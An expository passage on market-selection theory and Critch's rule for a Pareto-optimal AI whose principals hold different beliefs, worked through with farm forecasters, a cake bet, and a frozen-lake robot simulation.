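The index adds the logarithm of the discount factor to a measure of accuracy, so people can make up for bad forecasts by being patient. Suppose the neighbour's discount factor is 0.95 and Ruth wants to match the neighbour's index. Her relative entropy is 0.020, so she needs

ln β = ln 0.95 + 0.020 = −0.031

which gives a discount factor of about 0.969. The table shows what other forecasters would need.

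| Forecast of a wet spring (truth 0.6) | Relative entropy | Discount factor needed to match the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.950 |
| 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.955 |
| 0.5 (Ruth) | 0.020 | 0.969 |
| 0.7 | 0.023 | 0.972 |
| 0.8 (Omar) | 0.105 | 1.055 |

If Ruth's discount factor is 0.98, her index is higher and the neighbour vanishes despite being exactly right. With logarithmic utility, this happens because Ruth saves 98% of her wealth each year while the neighbour saves 95%. She loses about 2% a year to the neighbour through bad bets but saves about 3% more. If they start with equal consumption, she consumes about three times as much as the neighbour after 100 typical springs. If the total harvest never varies, the price of a wet claim goes to 0.5 and stays wrong, although the neighbour knew the true probability. Blume and Easley conclude that when people differ in patience, prices need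 not converge to the most accurate beliefs in the market.

Omar can't do the same, because he would need a discount factor above 1. That would mean caring more about next year than about this one, and in the model everyone's discount factor must be below 1. Against a neighbour with a discount factor of 0.95, a trader whose forecast is below about 0.44 or above about 0.75 can't survive, however patient they are.

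How much inaccuracy patience can offset also depends on how often people bet, because the index compares the loss from one forecast with the impatience of one period. If the farm had three such bets a year and Ruth were equally wrong about each, she would lose 0.060 a year. To match the neighbour she would then need an annual discount factor of about 1.009, which is impossible. Small differences in patience therefore matter most when people bet rarely or when their forecasts are almost equally good. If two people have identical beliefs, the more patient one ends up with all the wealth in the long run.

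### What Massari corrected

The index works for traders whose beliefs never change. Blume and Easley (2006) also wanted a test for traders who revise their beliefs. They added up the loss each trader should expect in each period, given everything that had happened before it. Their Theorem 8 implied that if one trader's total exceeded another's by an amount that grew without limit, the trader with the larger total would vanish. Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, gave a counterexample.

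A later paper, Massari's *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (2017), describes a market in which traders bet on a fair coin. Ann always puts the chance of heads at 2/3 and Ben always puts it at 1/3, so they are equally wrong. Carl copies whichever of them has the better record so far, and uses 1/2 when their records are equal. All three have logarithmic utility and are equally patient. The traders' names are added here, but Massari calls Carl's approach the "Follow the Leader Strategy" and points out that some internet brokers offer a version of it.

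Carl vanishes, although by the test in Theorem 8 he should end up with everything. His forecast is exactly right whenever Ann and Ben are level, and exactly as wrong as theirs at all other times. Because the coin is fair, they keep drawing level forever. Each time they are level, Carl gives a probability of 1/2 to whatever happens next, but one of them gives it 2/3 and takes the lead. Carl loses a quarter of his position relative to that person, since 1/2 divided by 2/3 is 3/4. He then copies the leader, so he keeps pace but never makes up the loss, and he loses another quarter the next time they draw level. After ten ties he has less than 6% of the position he would otherwise have.

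The test counts Carl's knowledge of the true odds at each tie in his favor, even though he ends up behind the person in front whichever way the coin falls. Sandroni's test avoids this mistake by using the average loss per period instead of the total, but it can't detect that Carl vanishes either, because the average gap between him and the others shrinks to zero. According to Massari, Theorem 8 can fail only when the gap between two traders' log-scores grows more slowly than the number of periods. With the fixed forecasts on the farm, the gap grows by a steady amount each spring, so the survival index is reliable.

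Carl's case also shows why comparing traders in pairs isn't enough. Whenever Ann has had a long bad run, Carl has been copying Ben and is far ahead of her. He is likewise far ahead of Ben after Ben's long bad runs. Both situations occur infinitely often, so neither Ann nor Ben alone drives Carl out.

### Comparing a trader with the price

Massari's solution is to compare each trader with the market price, which contains everyone's influence at once. Let q be what a trader would pay today for a crate of apples delivered in year t if a particular history of the weather has occurred by then. A trader vanishes if and only if

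βᵗ × P / q → 0

with probability one, where β is her discount factor and P is the probability she gave to the history that actually occurs. In other words, in the futures that really happen, the price of consumption keeps rising relative to what she thinks it is worth.

The proof follows directly from the earlier equation, in which a trader buys claims on a given history until their value to her, βᵗ × P × u′(c), equals the price q times a constant. If βᵗ × P / q goes to zero, u′(c) must go to infinity, so her consumption goes to zero. Conversely, if her consumption goes to zero, βᵗ × P / q must also go to zero. Other traders affect her only through q.

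This would be hard to use if we had to work out all the prices first. Massari shows that we don't, because however the traders feel about risk, q stays within a fixed factor of

β₁ᵗP₁ + β₂ᵗP₂ + β₃ᵗP₃ + …

with one term for each trader. The reason is again that consumption is bounded. At every date somebody gets a decent share and nobody gets more than the total, so marginal utilities can push the price away from this sum only by a limited amount. We can therefore test any trader by dividing her own term by the sum of everyone's. For fixed forecasts, the term with the highest survival index swamps the others, and the test gives the same answer as before. Carl fails it because his term becomes negligible next to Ann's and Ben's together.

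If all traders are equally patient, the discount factors cancel, leaving, up to that fixed factor, the probability that a Bayesian would give to the history if she started with every trader's beliefs as a candidate model. So a trader vanishes if and only if her record becomes infinitely worse than this Bayesian's. The market in the previous section was exactly a Bayesian learner, but only with logarithmic utility. Massari's result shows that the market is roughly a Bayesian learner with other utilities too, as Blume and Easley had conjectured in 1993.

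Attitudes to risk can still matter indirectly if a trader takes their beliefs from the price. Suppose one trader always believes whatever the prices imply, while the lead among the other traders keeps changing hands. Everyone has the same discount factor and the same coefficient of risk aversion, and the total to be shared never varies. Massari finds that the price-follower survives without taking over if the coefficient is 1, ends up with everything if it is above 1, and ends up with nothing if it is below 1. This is the saving effect from Dina and Farah's table. When the coefficient is above 1, the other traders all think they have found good bets and spend some of the expected gains now. The price-follower sees no bargains and so saves more than they do. When the coefficient is below 1, the other traders save more than the price-follower.

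Attitudes to risk also affect who vanishes faster, and adding a third trader can reverse the order. In another of Massari's examples, the true chance of an event is 0.5. One trader believes it is 0.6 and has a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, and another believes it is 0.7 and has a coefficient of 5. If these two are alone in the market, the second vanishes. If a third trader who knows the true chance joins them, both vanish, but the first loses consumption faster because the second makes much smaller bets.

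## Why would an AI shift its priorities toward the better forecaster?

An AI's priorities shift because its owners want them to, at least when they draw up the plan. Ruth and Omar both prefer a plan that shifts priority toward whoever forecasts the weather better. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out how much the priorities must shift after each observation for a plan to be Pareto optimal. Critch was thinking of larger partnerships, such as two nations that might build one extremely powerful AI together. If they can't agree on what it should do, each may build its own, and the resulting race would leave both with less time to make their systems safe. A plan that isn't Pareto optimal makes this more likely, because a nation that could have been offered more at no loss to the other may walk away.

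*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) restated the result with more everyday uses in mind, such as office software that serves a whole team. An experiment followed a year later.

### Betting on the colour of a cake

The economist John Harsanyi proved that when people share beliefs, a Pareto optimal plan maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. If Ruth and Omar agreed about the weather, the AI could choose a weight for each of them and never change it.

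In Critch's example of how this breaks down, Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to divide a cake. The robot can give the whole cake to either of them or cut it in half. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
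| Toss a fair coin for the whole cake | 15 | 15 |
| Always cut it in half | 20 | 20 |
| All to Alice if red, all to Bob if green | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |

Suppose two people disagree about the colour of a cake. Both would rather share it than toss a coin for it, since the second half of a cake is worth less to them than the first, but they would like a bet on the colour even better because each expects to win.

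No robot with fixed weights can carry out this bet. Suppose it looks at the cake, then picks the option with the highest sum of r times Alice's utility and 1 − r times Bob's. Giving Alice everything scores 30r, giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r), and cutting the cake scores 20. None of these scores depends on the colour, so if r is between 1/3 and 2/3 the robot always cuts the cake, and outside that range the same person always gets all of it. At exactly 1/3, cutting the cake ties with giving it all to Bob, so the robot could let the colour break the tie. But then Alice never gets more than half, and she expects at most 20 instead of 27.

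The bet works if the robot starts by giving Alice and Bob a weight of 0.5 each, then multiplies each weight by the probability that person gave to the colour the robot sees. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.05. Giving Alice everything scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, cutting the cake scores 10, and giving Bob everything scores 1.5. If the cake is green, Alice's and Bob's numbers swap.

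Alice and Bob would bet only if they disagreed enough. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them, and they would rather share. The weights would still move to 0.3 and 0.2, but the robot stops cutting the cake in half only when one person's weight is more than twice the other's.

Alice and Bob agree on the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for agreement that arises when people's differences in taste and belief cancel out. In a podcast interview (Filan 2020), Critch said he doesn't regard the result as a recommendation either.

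### The rule for priority weights

The general rule covers an AI that acts repeatedly and can affect what happens next. Each principal has a model of how the world responds to the AI's actions and what the AI will observe, and a utility for every possible history. Such a model is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The principals' models must have the same actions, observations and number of steps, but the principals can disagree about everything else. The AI remembers everything it has seen and done.

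At each step, a Pareto optimal AI chooses the action that maximises

w(Ruth) × P(Ruth) × E(Ruth) + w(Omar) × P(Omar) × E(Omar)

Here w is a principal's starting weight, and P is the probability she gave to everything the AI has observed so far, given the actions it took. E is the utility she expects, by her own beliefs updated on those observations, if the AI takes the action now and follows the plan afterwards. Her priority weight at that moment is w × P.

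For the five springs in the earlier table, with equal starting weights, the priority weights move like this:

| Spring | Ruth's w × P | Omar's w × P | Ruth's share of the weight | Omar's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1: wet | 0.25 | 0.4 | 38% | 62% |
| 2: wet | 0.125 | 0.32 | 28% | 72% |
| 3: dry | 0.0625 | 0.064 | 49% | 51% |
| 4: wet | 0.0313 | 0.0512 | 38% | 62% |
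| 5: dry | 0.0156 | 0.0102 | 60% | 40% |

Only the ratio between the two numbers matters, so it makes no difference that both are shrinking.

The rule also requires the AI to use each principal's own beliefs when it works out what is good for them. Suppose it has to choose seed for Omar's wheat, and Omar wants as much wheat as possible. A thirsty variety yields 10 tonnes in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, while a hardy variety yields 7 either way. Omar forecasts a 0.8 chance of a wet year, which gives the thirsty seed an average yield of 8.4 tonnes, so the AI plants it. The true chance is 0.6, which gives an average of only 6.8 tonnes, less than the hardy seed's 7. Omar's mistake therefore harms him both through the worse seed and through the priority he loses in dry years.

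The rule doesn't use the AI's own forecasts. Even if the AI knew more about springs than either owner, it would still plant thirsty seed for Omar, unless he had said beforehand that he would take its forecasts as evidence.

This is less strange if the owners have already heard everything relevant. Critch assumes that each owner knows what the other believes and that neither wants to change their mind any further. He calls this assumption critical but doesn't think it's realistic. If Omar has watched springs that Ruth hasn't, she ought to want his records, and she might give up some of her starting weight to get them.

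Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start from the same beliefs can't go on disagreeing once each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows it, and so on. This suggests that disagreements like Ruth and Omar's shouldn't exist. Filan put this to Critch, who answered that people start from different beliefs because they differ in their genes and cultures. He also doubted that people ever fully know what they disagree about. In his experience, if two people keep talking, they always find some confusion or difference in information behind a lasting disagreement. Different starting beliefs would explain why such disagreements exist, but Critch's doubt makes it harder to satisfy the rule's assumption that people know how their beliefs differ.

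### Why every Pareto optimal plan follows the rule

The proof is short, and Critch told Filan that "the only thing special about it is bothering to think about it."

Take every plan the AI could follow and plot it as a point, with Ruth's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Omar's on the vertical, each by their own beliefs. The AI can also toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between two plans and then stick to whichever it gets. The point for this mixed plan lies on the straight line between the other two, so the points fill a convex shape, one without any dents. A Pareto optimal plan lies on the upper right edge. Because there are no dents, we can lay a ruler against the shape at that point so that the whole shape is on one side of it. The slope of the ruler gives the weights. Of all the plans, those touching the ruler have the highest value of

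w(Ruth) × U(Ruth) + w(Omar) × U(Omar)

So every Pareto optimal plan maximises a sum like this for some pair of weights. (If one weight is zero, a plan can maximise the sum and still waste things that the ignored person would have liked. Critch avoids this problem by counting a plan as Pareto optimal unless another plan is better for both people.)

At a corner of the shape, the ruler can tilt and still touch the same point, so many pairs of weights lead to the same plan. The cake bet is at a corner and is the best plan for any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11. Along a straight edge, one pair of weights makes a whole range of plans tie for best, some better for Ruth and some for Omar. Critch lists this as an unsolved practical problem, because the two sides may have agreed on one particular point on that edge.

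Suppose that before the AI starts work, somebody tosses a coin that lands heads with probability w(Ruth) and hides the result. If it's heads, the world works as Ruth believes and only her utility counts. If it's tails, the world works as Omar believes and only his counts. The average score of any plan in this game is w(Ruth) × U(Ruth) + w(Omar) × U(Omar), the same sum as before. So the best plan for two people who disagree is also the best plan for one decision-maker who knows everything about the game except how the coin fell.

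That decision-maker can learn about the coin from what she sees, using Bayes' rule as the statistician who watched the betting market did. If she starts at 50% for heads, one wet spring takes her to 38%. She then chooses the action with the highest expected score, which is

probability of heads × E(Ruth) + probability of tails × E(Omar)

By Bayes' rule, these probabilities are proportional to w × P for each person, which gives the rule above. To find the full plan, she chooses the best last action for every history that could lead up to it, then the best second-to-last action given those choices, and so on back to the start.

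If Ruth and Omar have the same beliefs, P is the same for both, so their shares of the weight never change and we get Harsanyi's fixed weights back.

Nobody on the farm believes in the coin, which is an odd thing to believe in because it links how the weather works to whether orchards matter more than wheat. Many people feel that they can find answers to moral questions by observing the world. Critch speculates that a person roughly following the rule on behalf of several outlooks might have that feeling as the evidence moved them from one set of goals towards another. He gives no evidence that anyone is like this.

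### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tried the rule in a small simulation. A robot moves north, south, east or west on a grid of squares representing a frozen lake. One principal wants the robot to reach a square marked 1 and believes that it always moves in the direction it chooses. The other wants it to reach a square marked 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that a fifth of its moves take it to a neighbouring square it didn't intend. They used a standard approximate method to compute the best plan for the combined problem at 331 values of the weights, then ran the simulation.

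In one run, the ice wasn't slippery. The robot headed for square 2 in the top right corner. By frame 9 it had made eight moves in a row without slipping, and it then turned down and went to square 1 instead.

The principal who expected a perfect grip gave every successful move a probability of 1, and the principal who expected slippery ice gave it 0.8. Whatever their weights were at the start, eight successes therefore multiplied the second principal's weight relative to the first's by 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, a loss of about five sixths.

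In the other run, the ice was slippery and the robot slipped on its first move. The principal who expected a perfect grip had given a slip zero probability, so his priority weight fell to zero and no later evidence could raise it. The robot went to square 2.

Desai and colleagues worried that a losing principal might want to end the partnership, so they also measured how much reward the loser would expect at each point on the robot's path. From each point, they ran 100 simulations in which the world worked as the loser believed, and averaged the loser's reward. On the firm ice, the principal who believed in slips still expected a good chance of reaching square 2 until frame 9, when her expected reward fell sharply. Her optimism makes sense because a single slip would have given her all the weight, and she thought each move had a one in five chance of producing one. The expected reward of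 the principal who believed in a perfect grip vanished after one move.

So someone who is losing under this rule may not feel it until quite late. I would be cautious about concluding much more from two runs on a small grid.

The referees for NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, had similar reservations in their published comments (2018). One wanted more experiments. Another pointed out that the grid has very few squares and that the robot always knows where it is, although the theorem covers robots that don't. The same referee also objected to "reinforcement learning" in the title, since the robot calculates its plan from models it already has and doesn't learn from rewards.

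### The same equation in economics

The economists' condition for a Pareto optimal allocation was that the product

w × βᵗ × P × u′(c)

must be the same for everyone who shares the harvest. Each part has a counterpart in the rule for the AI.

| Part | In the market | For the AI |
|---|---|---|
| w | Depends on what the trader owns at the start | Depends on what the principals agree when they set up the AI |
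| βᵗ | Discount factor, compounded over t periods | Part of the utility, which covers the whole history |
| P | Probability the trader gave to the weather so far | Probability the principal gave to the AI's observations, given its actions |
| u′(c) | Value of a little more consumption | Change in expected utility when the AI changes its action slightly |

To get from one to the other, suppose that the AI's only action each year is to divide a harvest of apples between Ruth and Omar, and that their utilities add up over the years as in the economic model. Under the rule it maximises

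w(Ruth) × P(Ruth) × βᵗ × u(Ruth's crates) + w(Omar) × P(Omar) × βᵗ × u(Omar's crates)

At the best division, moving one more crate across gains nothing, which is the economists' condition.

With logarithmic utility and equal patience, each person's share of the apples then equals their share of the priority weight. After the five springs in the table, Ruth gets 60% of the apples, which is also her share of her and Omar's combined money after the same springs in the simple betting market. If both had a risk aversion coefficient of 2, she would still have 60% of the weight but get only 55% of the apples, so a priority weight isn't a direct measure of what somebody gets.

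Economists write about fixed welfare weights and Critch writes about shifting ones, but both describe the same plan. Judged from the beginning, the plan maximises a weighted sum whose weights never change. By year five, the AI is maximising a sum in which each person's starting weight is multiplied by the probability they gave to what happened in the first four years. In the cake example, a robot fails if it ignores those probabilities and applies its starting weights again after seeing the colour.

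Filan asked Critch why nobody had proved the theorem before 2017. Critch guessed that researchers who study sequences of decisions and researchers who study beliefs hadn't combined their work. But economists had already combined the two in Blume and Easley's 2006 theorem, which contains the product of a starting weight and a probability. Neither *Servant of Many Masters* nor the 2018 paper cites any work on market selection, so the AI researchers seem to have reached the equation on their own.

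### Where an AI differs from a market

Ruth and Omar's bets don't change the weather, but an AI's actions often affect what it sees. Suppose the owners disagree about whether a new fertiliser works. That disagreement will move the weights only if the AI tries the fertiliser, perhaps on a small plot, and both owners expect the result to go their way. They may therefore want the AI to run tests whose only use is to settle who was right. In the cake example, if finding out the colour meant a loss for both owners, Alice and Bob would each accept a loss of up to 7 for the sake of the bet, although neither cares about the colour.

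The theorem for the AI also holds over any number of steps, even the single step in the cake example. The selection results describe the limit as the number of steps grows without bound, and an AI may stop long before then. If Omar starts with half of the weight, he still has about 30% after ten typical years. If the owners' agreement ends there, it makes little sense to ask whether his weight goes to zero.

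The utilities of an AI's principals also don't need to satisfy the Inada condition, which in the economic theorem kept the optimal plan from leaving anyone with nothing. In the cake example, the utilities run from 0 to 30, and the loser gets nothing. The same could happen on the farm. If each owner valued every crate equally, the AI would give the whole harvest each year to whoever had more weight. According to the table, Omar would get everything after each of the first four springs, and Ruth would get everything after the fifth.

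A ceiling on the winner's utility can also protect the loser. If Ruth wants twenty crates and has no use for more, Omar gets the rest, however little weight he has left.

Losing weight harms a principal even less if the principals' goals don't conflict. If both squares on the frozen lake had been in the same place, the principal who was wrong about the ice would have lost her weight but still got her reward. If Ruth and Omar both cared only about the total harvest, the weights would just determine whose forecast counted for more when the AI chose the seed. Omar would probably be better off after losing weight, although he wouldn't expect to be.

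Finally, a trader in a market reveals her beliefs by betting her own money, whereas the AI has to be told them. One of the NIPS referees doubted that people could or would state their beliefs precisely enough. Another liked the rule because it gives principals a reason to supply a model that fits the facts, and thought this removed the problem of cheating, but a principal can still sometimes gain by lying. Suppose Alice thinks the chance of a red cake is 0.7, Bob thinks it is 0.45, and they start with equal weights. If both are honest, neither person's weight reaches twice the other's, so they share the cake and get 20 each. If Alice claims to be 95% sure of red, her weight after a red cake is 2.1 times Bob's and she gets the whole cake, worth 30 to her. By her real beliefs she now expects 0.7 × 30 = 21, so she gains by lying. Bob, by his beliefs, expects only 16.5. Critch had listed getting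 honest reports among the problems still to solve.

### What other researchers have done with it

Critch's rule seems to have led to very little further work. In 2020 Critch told Filan that people from various groups had taken an interest but that there had been no flurry of follow-ups, and no paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to use the rule or dispute it. Recent work on AI systems that serve many people is mostly about differences in what they want. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) looks for a single objective for training one model on behalf of several types of user, and its natural candidate is an average over the types, which is a fixed weighting. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats alignment as a problem of combining people's judgments into one objective. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) drops the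 assumption that everyone starts with the same beliefs, but it is about how humans and AIs could come to agree, whereas Critch's rule is for people who have stopped trying to agree.

The closest recent work, *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026), studies an AI whose principals share the same beliefs but differ in patience, as measured by their discount factors. It doesn't cite Critch, but its AI's priorities also shift, through the βᵗ in the economists' condition.

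In one example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once. In the year they expand, each loses $1 million instead of earning $3 million, and after that each earns $6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, so he cares little about years beyond the next one. Alice would expand at once and Bob never would. An AI that maximises the sum of their utilities waits exactly two years and then expands.

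| When the AI expands the hotel | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After 1 year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After 2 years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After 3 years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice's priority weight relative to Bob's doubles every year, because 2/3 is twice 1/3. If the AI delays the expansion another year, Bob always gains 2.5 times as much as Alice loses, with both amounts measured from that year. So the AI waits while her relative weight is 1 and then 2, and expands when it reaches 4.

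Bahmani and colleagues prove that this happens in general. After some finite number of steps, the AI should do whatever is best for the most patient principal, and use the next most patient principal's preferences only to break ties. To follow this plan, the AI only has to track the date, because the ratio of the weights depends on nothing else. For Ruth and Omar, it would also have to record the weather.

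## How fast does weight shift, and what if people learn?

With each spring the AI records, the logarithm of the ratio between two people's priority weights changes, on average, by the difference between their relative entropies. If the neighbour joined the farm as a third principal with the same starting weight as Ruth, this logarithm would grow by an average of 0.020 a spring in the neighbour's favour. The logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so the neighbour would outweigh Ruth by 99 to 1 after about 228 typical springs. Reaching that ratio against Omar would take about 44.

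Better forecasters keep their weight for much longer, because relative entropy is roughly proportional to the square of the error. Halving the error makes the shift take about four times as long.

| Fixed forecast (truth 0.6) | Observations until the neighbour leads 99 to 1 | At one a year | At one an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (Omar) | 44 | 44 years | 2 days |
| 0.5 (Ruth) | 228 | 228 years | 10 days |
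| 0.55 | 902 | 902 years | 38 days |
| 0.59 | about 22,000 | 22,000 years | 2.5 years |

These are averages, and luck can move the actual result far from them. After 228 springs, the logarithm of the neighbour's lead over Ruth has a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 3.0. Leads of 5 to 1 and 2,000 to 1 would both be unremarkable, and Ruth has a 6% chance of being ahead. If Ruth began with 99 times the neighbour's weight, reversing that ratio would take twice as long, about 456 typical springs.

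### What counts as an observation

An AI's priorities shift only when it observes something that bears on what its principals disagree about. An AI that manages a warehouse or answers customers could make thousands of such observations a day, so its priorities could shift almost completely within a week. Suppose, though, that Ruth and Omar agree about what a wet spring looks like and disagree only about how often one comes. An AI that reads the rain gauge every minute gets only one relevant observation a year.

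*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) models an economy in which some investors are wrong about its average growth rate. If everyone has the same preferences, these investors can't survive in the limit, but selection is "excessively slow" in Yan's calibrated model.

For example, suppose growth averages 2% a year with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and an investor expects 2.5%. If growth is normally distributed, his relative entropy is the square of his error divided by twice the variance, which is 0.25/18, or about 0.014 a year. Somebody who knew the true average would need about 330 years to get 99 to 1 ahead of him. Monthly figures wouldn't speed this up, because his error and the variance are both a twelfth as large for one month's growth, so each month has a twelfth of the year's relative entropy.

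*The Dynamics of Efficient Asset Trading with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Beker and Espino, 2008) reports that Cogley and Sargent also found slow selection in a calibrated economy where some people knew the true probabilities and others were too pessimistic. The pessimism took a long time to disappear from prices unless the well-informed people started with a large fraction of the wealth.

Selection is much faster when there are more things to bet on. *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013) calibrates a market with many assets, in which an investor whose estimates of expected returns are off by 20% loses almost 95% of his wealth in about 25 years. His log wealth falls by about 0.12 a year, slightly faster than Omar falls behind the neighbour. In earlier models with a single asset, the losses were modest.

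This happens because losses on separate bets add up, as in the earlier example of three bets a year. If Ruth made ten such errors a year, the neighbour would lead her by 99 to 1 after 23 years instead of 228. So the AI's priorities can shift faster between two principals who disagree a little about many things than between two who disagree strongly about one thing that rarely comes up.

### Scoring people who change their minds

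Ruth and Omar have so far kept the same forecasts whatever the weather did. Real people learn, though not always quickly. Blume and Easley's 2008 survey compares the housing market of Ithaca, New York, with developed financial markets. In Ithaca, people trade houses so rarely that they may learn from one another faster than they trade. In developed financial markets, trading is probably much faster than learning, and Blume and Easley expect shifts in wealth to matter most there. The AI can do the learning for its principals. If Omar has told it how he would revise his beliefs, it can revise them after every observation, even if he doesn't follow the weather himself.

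Suppose Ruth can't decide whether the chance of a wet spring is 0.5 or 0.6, and gives each a probability of one half. Her forecast for the first spring is 0.55. If that spring is wet, Bayes' rule moves her towards 0.6 and her next forecast is about 0.555. If the second spring is also wet, the AI will have multiplied her weight by 0.55 and then by 0.555, or by 0.305 in total. She gave the same probability at the start to two wet springs in a row (half of 0.5² plus half of 0.6²). The rule for priority weights therefore scores the beliefs that people held when they made the agreement, which already include how they would respond to evidence.

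Ruth's P is always the average of what her two models give. One of them is the neighbour's, so her P can never fall below half of the neighbour's P. In the long run the other model contributes nothing, so if they started with equal weight, the neighbour ends up with two thirds and Ruth with one third. By then they make the same forecasts, so Ruth stops losing weight, but she never regains what she lost by being unsure.

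The same thing happens if people start with a whole range of possibilities instead of a list. Let Ruth begin with a best guess of 0.5 and Omar with a best guess of 0.8, each held about as firmly as if it came from ten springs of experience. If 60% of springs are wet, their forecasts and weights develop like this:

| Springs | Ruth's forecast | Omar's forecast | Omar's share of the weight if both learn | Omar's share if neither learns |
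|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 37% | 30% |
| 100 | 0.591 | 0.618 | 29% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 0.599 | 0.602 | 28% | practically 0 |

Most of Omar's losses come in the early years, while he still expects too many wet springs. After a few hundred years the two of them agree and the weights stop moving. He never recovers his early losses, so his share stays at about 28%.

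Beker and Espino prove that this happens whenever everyone knows the odds are the same each period and nobody has ruled out the true odds. The final weights depend on the starting weights and on how much probability each person originally put near the truth. Ruth had put about 2.6 times as much near 0.6 as Omar had. They also show that a planner doesn't have to remember the whole past. On the farm, the AI would need only the current weights and each owner's current beliefs.

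A programmer might ask the owners after ten springs what they now believe, and mistakenly use those answers to score the same ten springs. Omar would say 0.7 and Ruth 0.55. Omar would then get 46% of the weight instead of 37%, because he would get credit for forecasts he made after seeing the results.

The problem is harder if Omar changes his mind in a way he didn't foresee. He might read a book about the climate, or just decide he had been wrong. The AI sees neither event, so it keeps using the beliefs that his original ones imply when it sets his weight and chooses seed for his wheat. The owners could write a new agreement, but Ruth would have to consent, and she may prefer the old one.

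### The price of an open mind

Learning the truth doesn't guarantee that a person keeps any weight. In one of Beker and Espino's examples, everybody's forecasts converge to the truth, yet wealth swings back and forth forever, and each trader holds almost all of it infinitely often. Weight depends on the total of all the errors that people make along the way, and that total can grow without limit if the errors shrink too slowly.

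Suppose Omar starts with no idea about springs and treats every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After t springs, his estimate is typically off by about √(0.24/t), where 0.24 is 0.6 × 0.4. For small errors, relative entropy is roughly the square of the error divided by twice 0.24, so his expected loss in the next spring is about

1/(2t)

The sum of 1/(2t) over the springs up to t is about half the logarithm of t. So Omar's weight, relative to that of someone who knew the chance all along, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√t. By this approximation, it has shrunk by a factor of 100 after 10,000 springs. The exact factor in this case is 81.

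Each extra number that a person has to estimate adds another half of ln t to their cumulative log loss. Blume and Easley (2006) proved that a market therefore selects for Bayesians whose prior beliefs allow for the truth and, among them, for those with the fewest free parameters. Those with more parameters also learn the truth, but their share of the wealth still shrinks toward zero.

Say Ruth assumes that the chance is the same every spring but doesn't know what it is, while Omar thinks it may depend on whether the previous spring was wet. Ruth has one number to estimate and Omar has two. If the previous spring makes no difference, both of Omar's estimates will converge to 0.6, but estimating the extra number will reduce his weight relative to Ruth's by a factor of roughly 100 after 10,000 observations. (The exact factor depends on their starting beliefs, and is about 40 if both treat all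 values as equally likely.) Ruth eventually ends up with all the weight because she happened to be right to ignore the previous spring.

This takes a very long time for a farm. Omar loses less from his extra number over 10,000 springs than Ruth would lose in 250 by sticking to her original forecast of 0.5. And if the previous spring matters even slightly, he gains far more than he risked. Suppose the chance of a wet spring is 0.65 after a wet one and 0.525 after a dry one, so that 60% of springs are still wet overall. After 1,000 springs, Omar would be ahead of Ruth by about 200 to 1. A principal whose AI will run for a limited time therefore has little reason to fear keeping an open mind.

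Blume and Easley's original result was about probabilities in the limit and held for almost every possible true value of the parameters. Beker and Espino strengthened it by showing that every Bayesian with the smallest number of parameters survives with probability one, whatever the true value is, as long as their prior allows for it.

### Survival as a contest in regret

Easley and colleagues compare Bayesians with no-regret learners, which come from computer science. A no-regret learner adjusts its bets according to how well they have paid, without starting from a list of models or assuming that the world has stable odds. Regret here is the learner's total shortfall against the best fixed strategy in hindsight. It is guaranteed to grow more slowly than time, so the average shortfall per period goes to zero.

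The best fixed strategy depends only on what happened, so it is the same for everyone and cancels when we subtract one trader's regret from another's. The difference is the logarithm of the ratio of their wealth, plus a constant set by their starting wealth. The paper therefore concludes that a trader survives if and only if her regret stays within a constant of every rival's. Priority weights follow the same equation, so this test also applies to principals.

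Even the neighbour has some regret. If 63 of the first 100 springs are wet, the best fixed split in hindsight was 63 to 37, and the neighbour bet 60 to 40. With two possible outcomes, the neighbour's regret averages about 0.5, however many springs pass. Regret also stays bounded for a Bayesian with a finite list that includes the truth, for the same reason that Ruth never fell below half of the neighbour's weight.

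With the best no-regret methods for this kind of betting, regret grows like the logarithm of time. Easley and colleagues prove that a learner with logarithmic regret, which computer scientists would normally count as a success, vanishes against the Bayesian whose list includes the truth. If one of two learners with logarithmic regret has regret that grows 10% faster than the other's, it also vanishes.

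One standard no-regret method places exactly the same bets as a Bayesian who starts by treating all odds as equally likely. So Omar is a no-regret learner when he is open-minded. His regret is half of ln t if springs have stable odds, and at most about ln t even if the weather follows no pattern.

### Slightly wrong beliefs

That guarantee is valuable because a Bayesian's advantage depends on the true model being among those she considers. If it isn't, she converges to the closest model she has, loses a fixed amount per period from then on, and vanishes against any no-regret learner.

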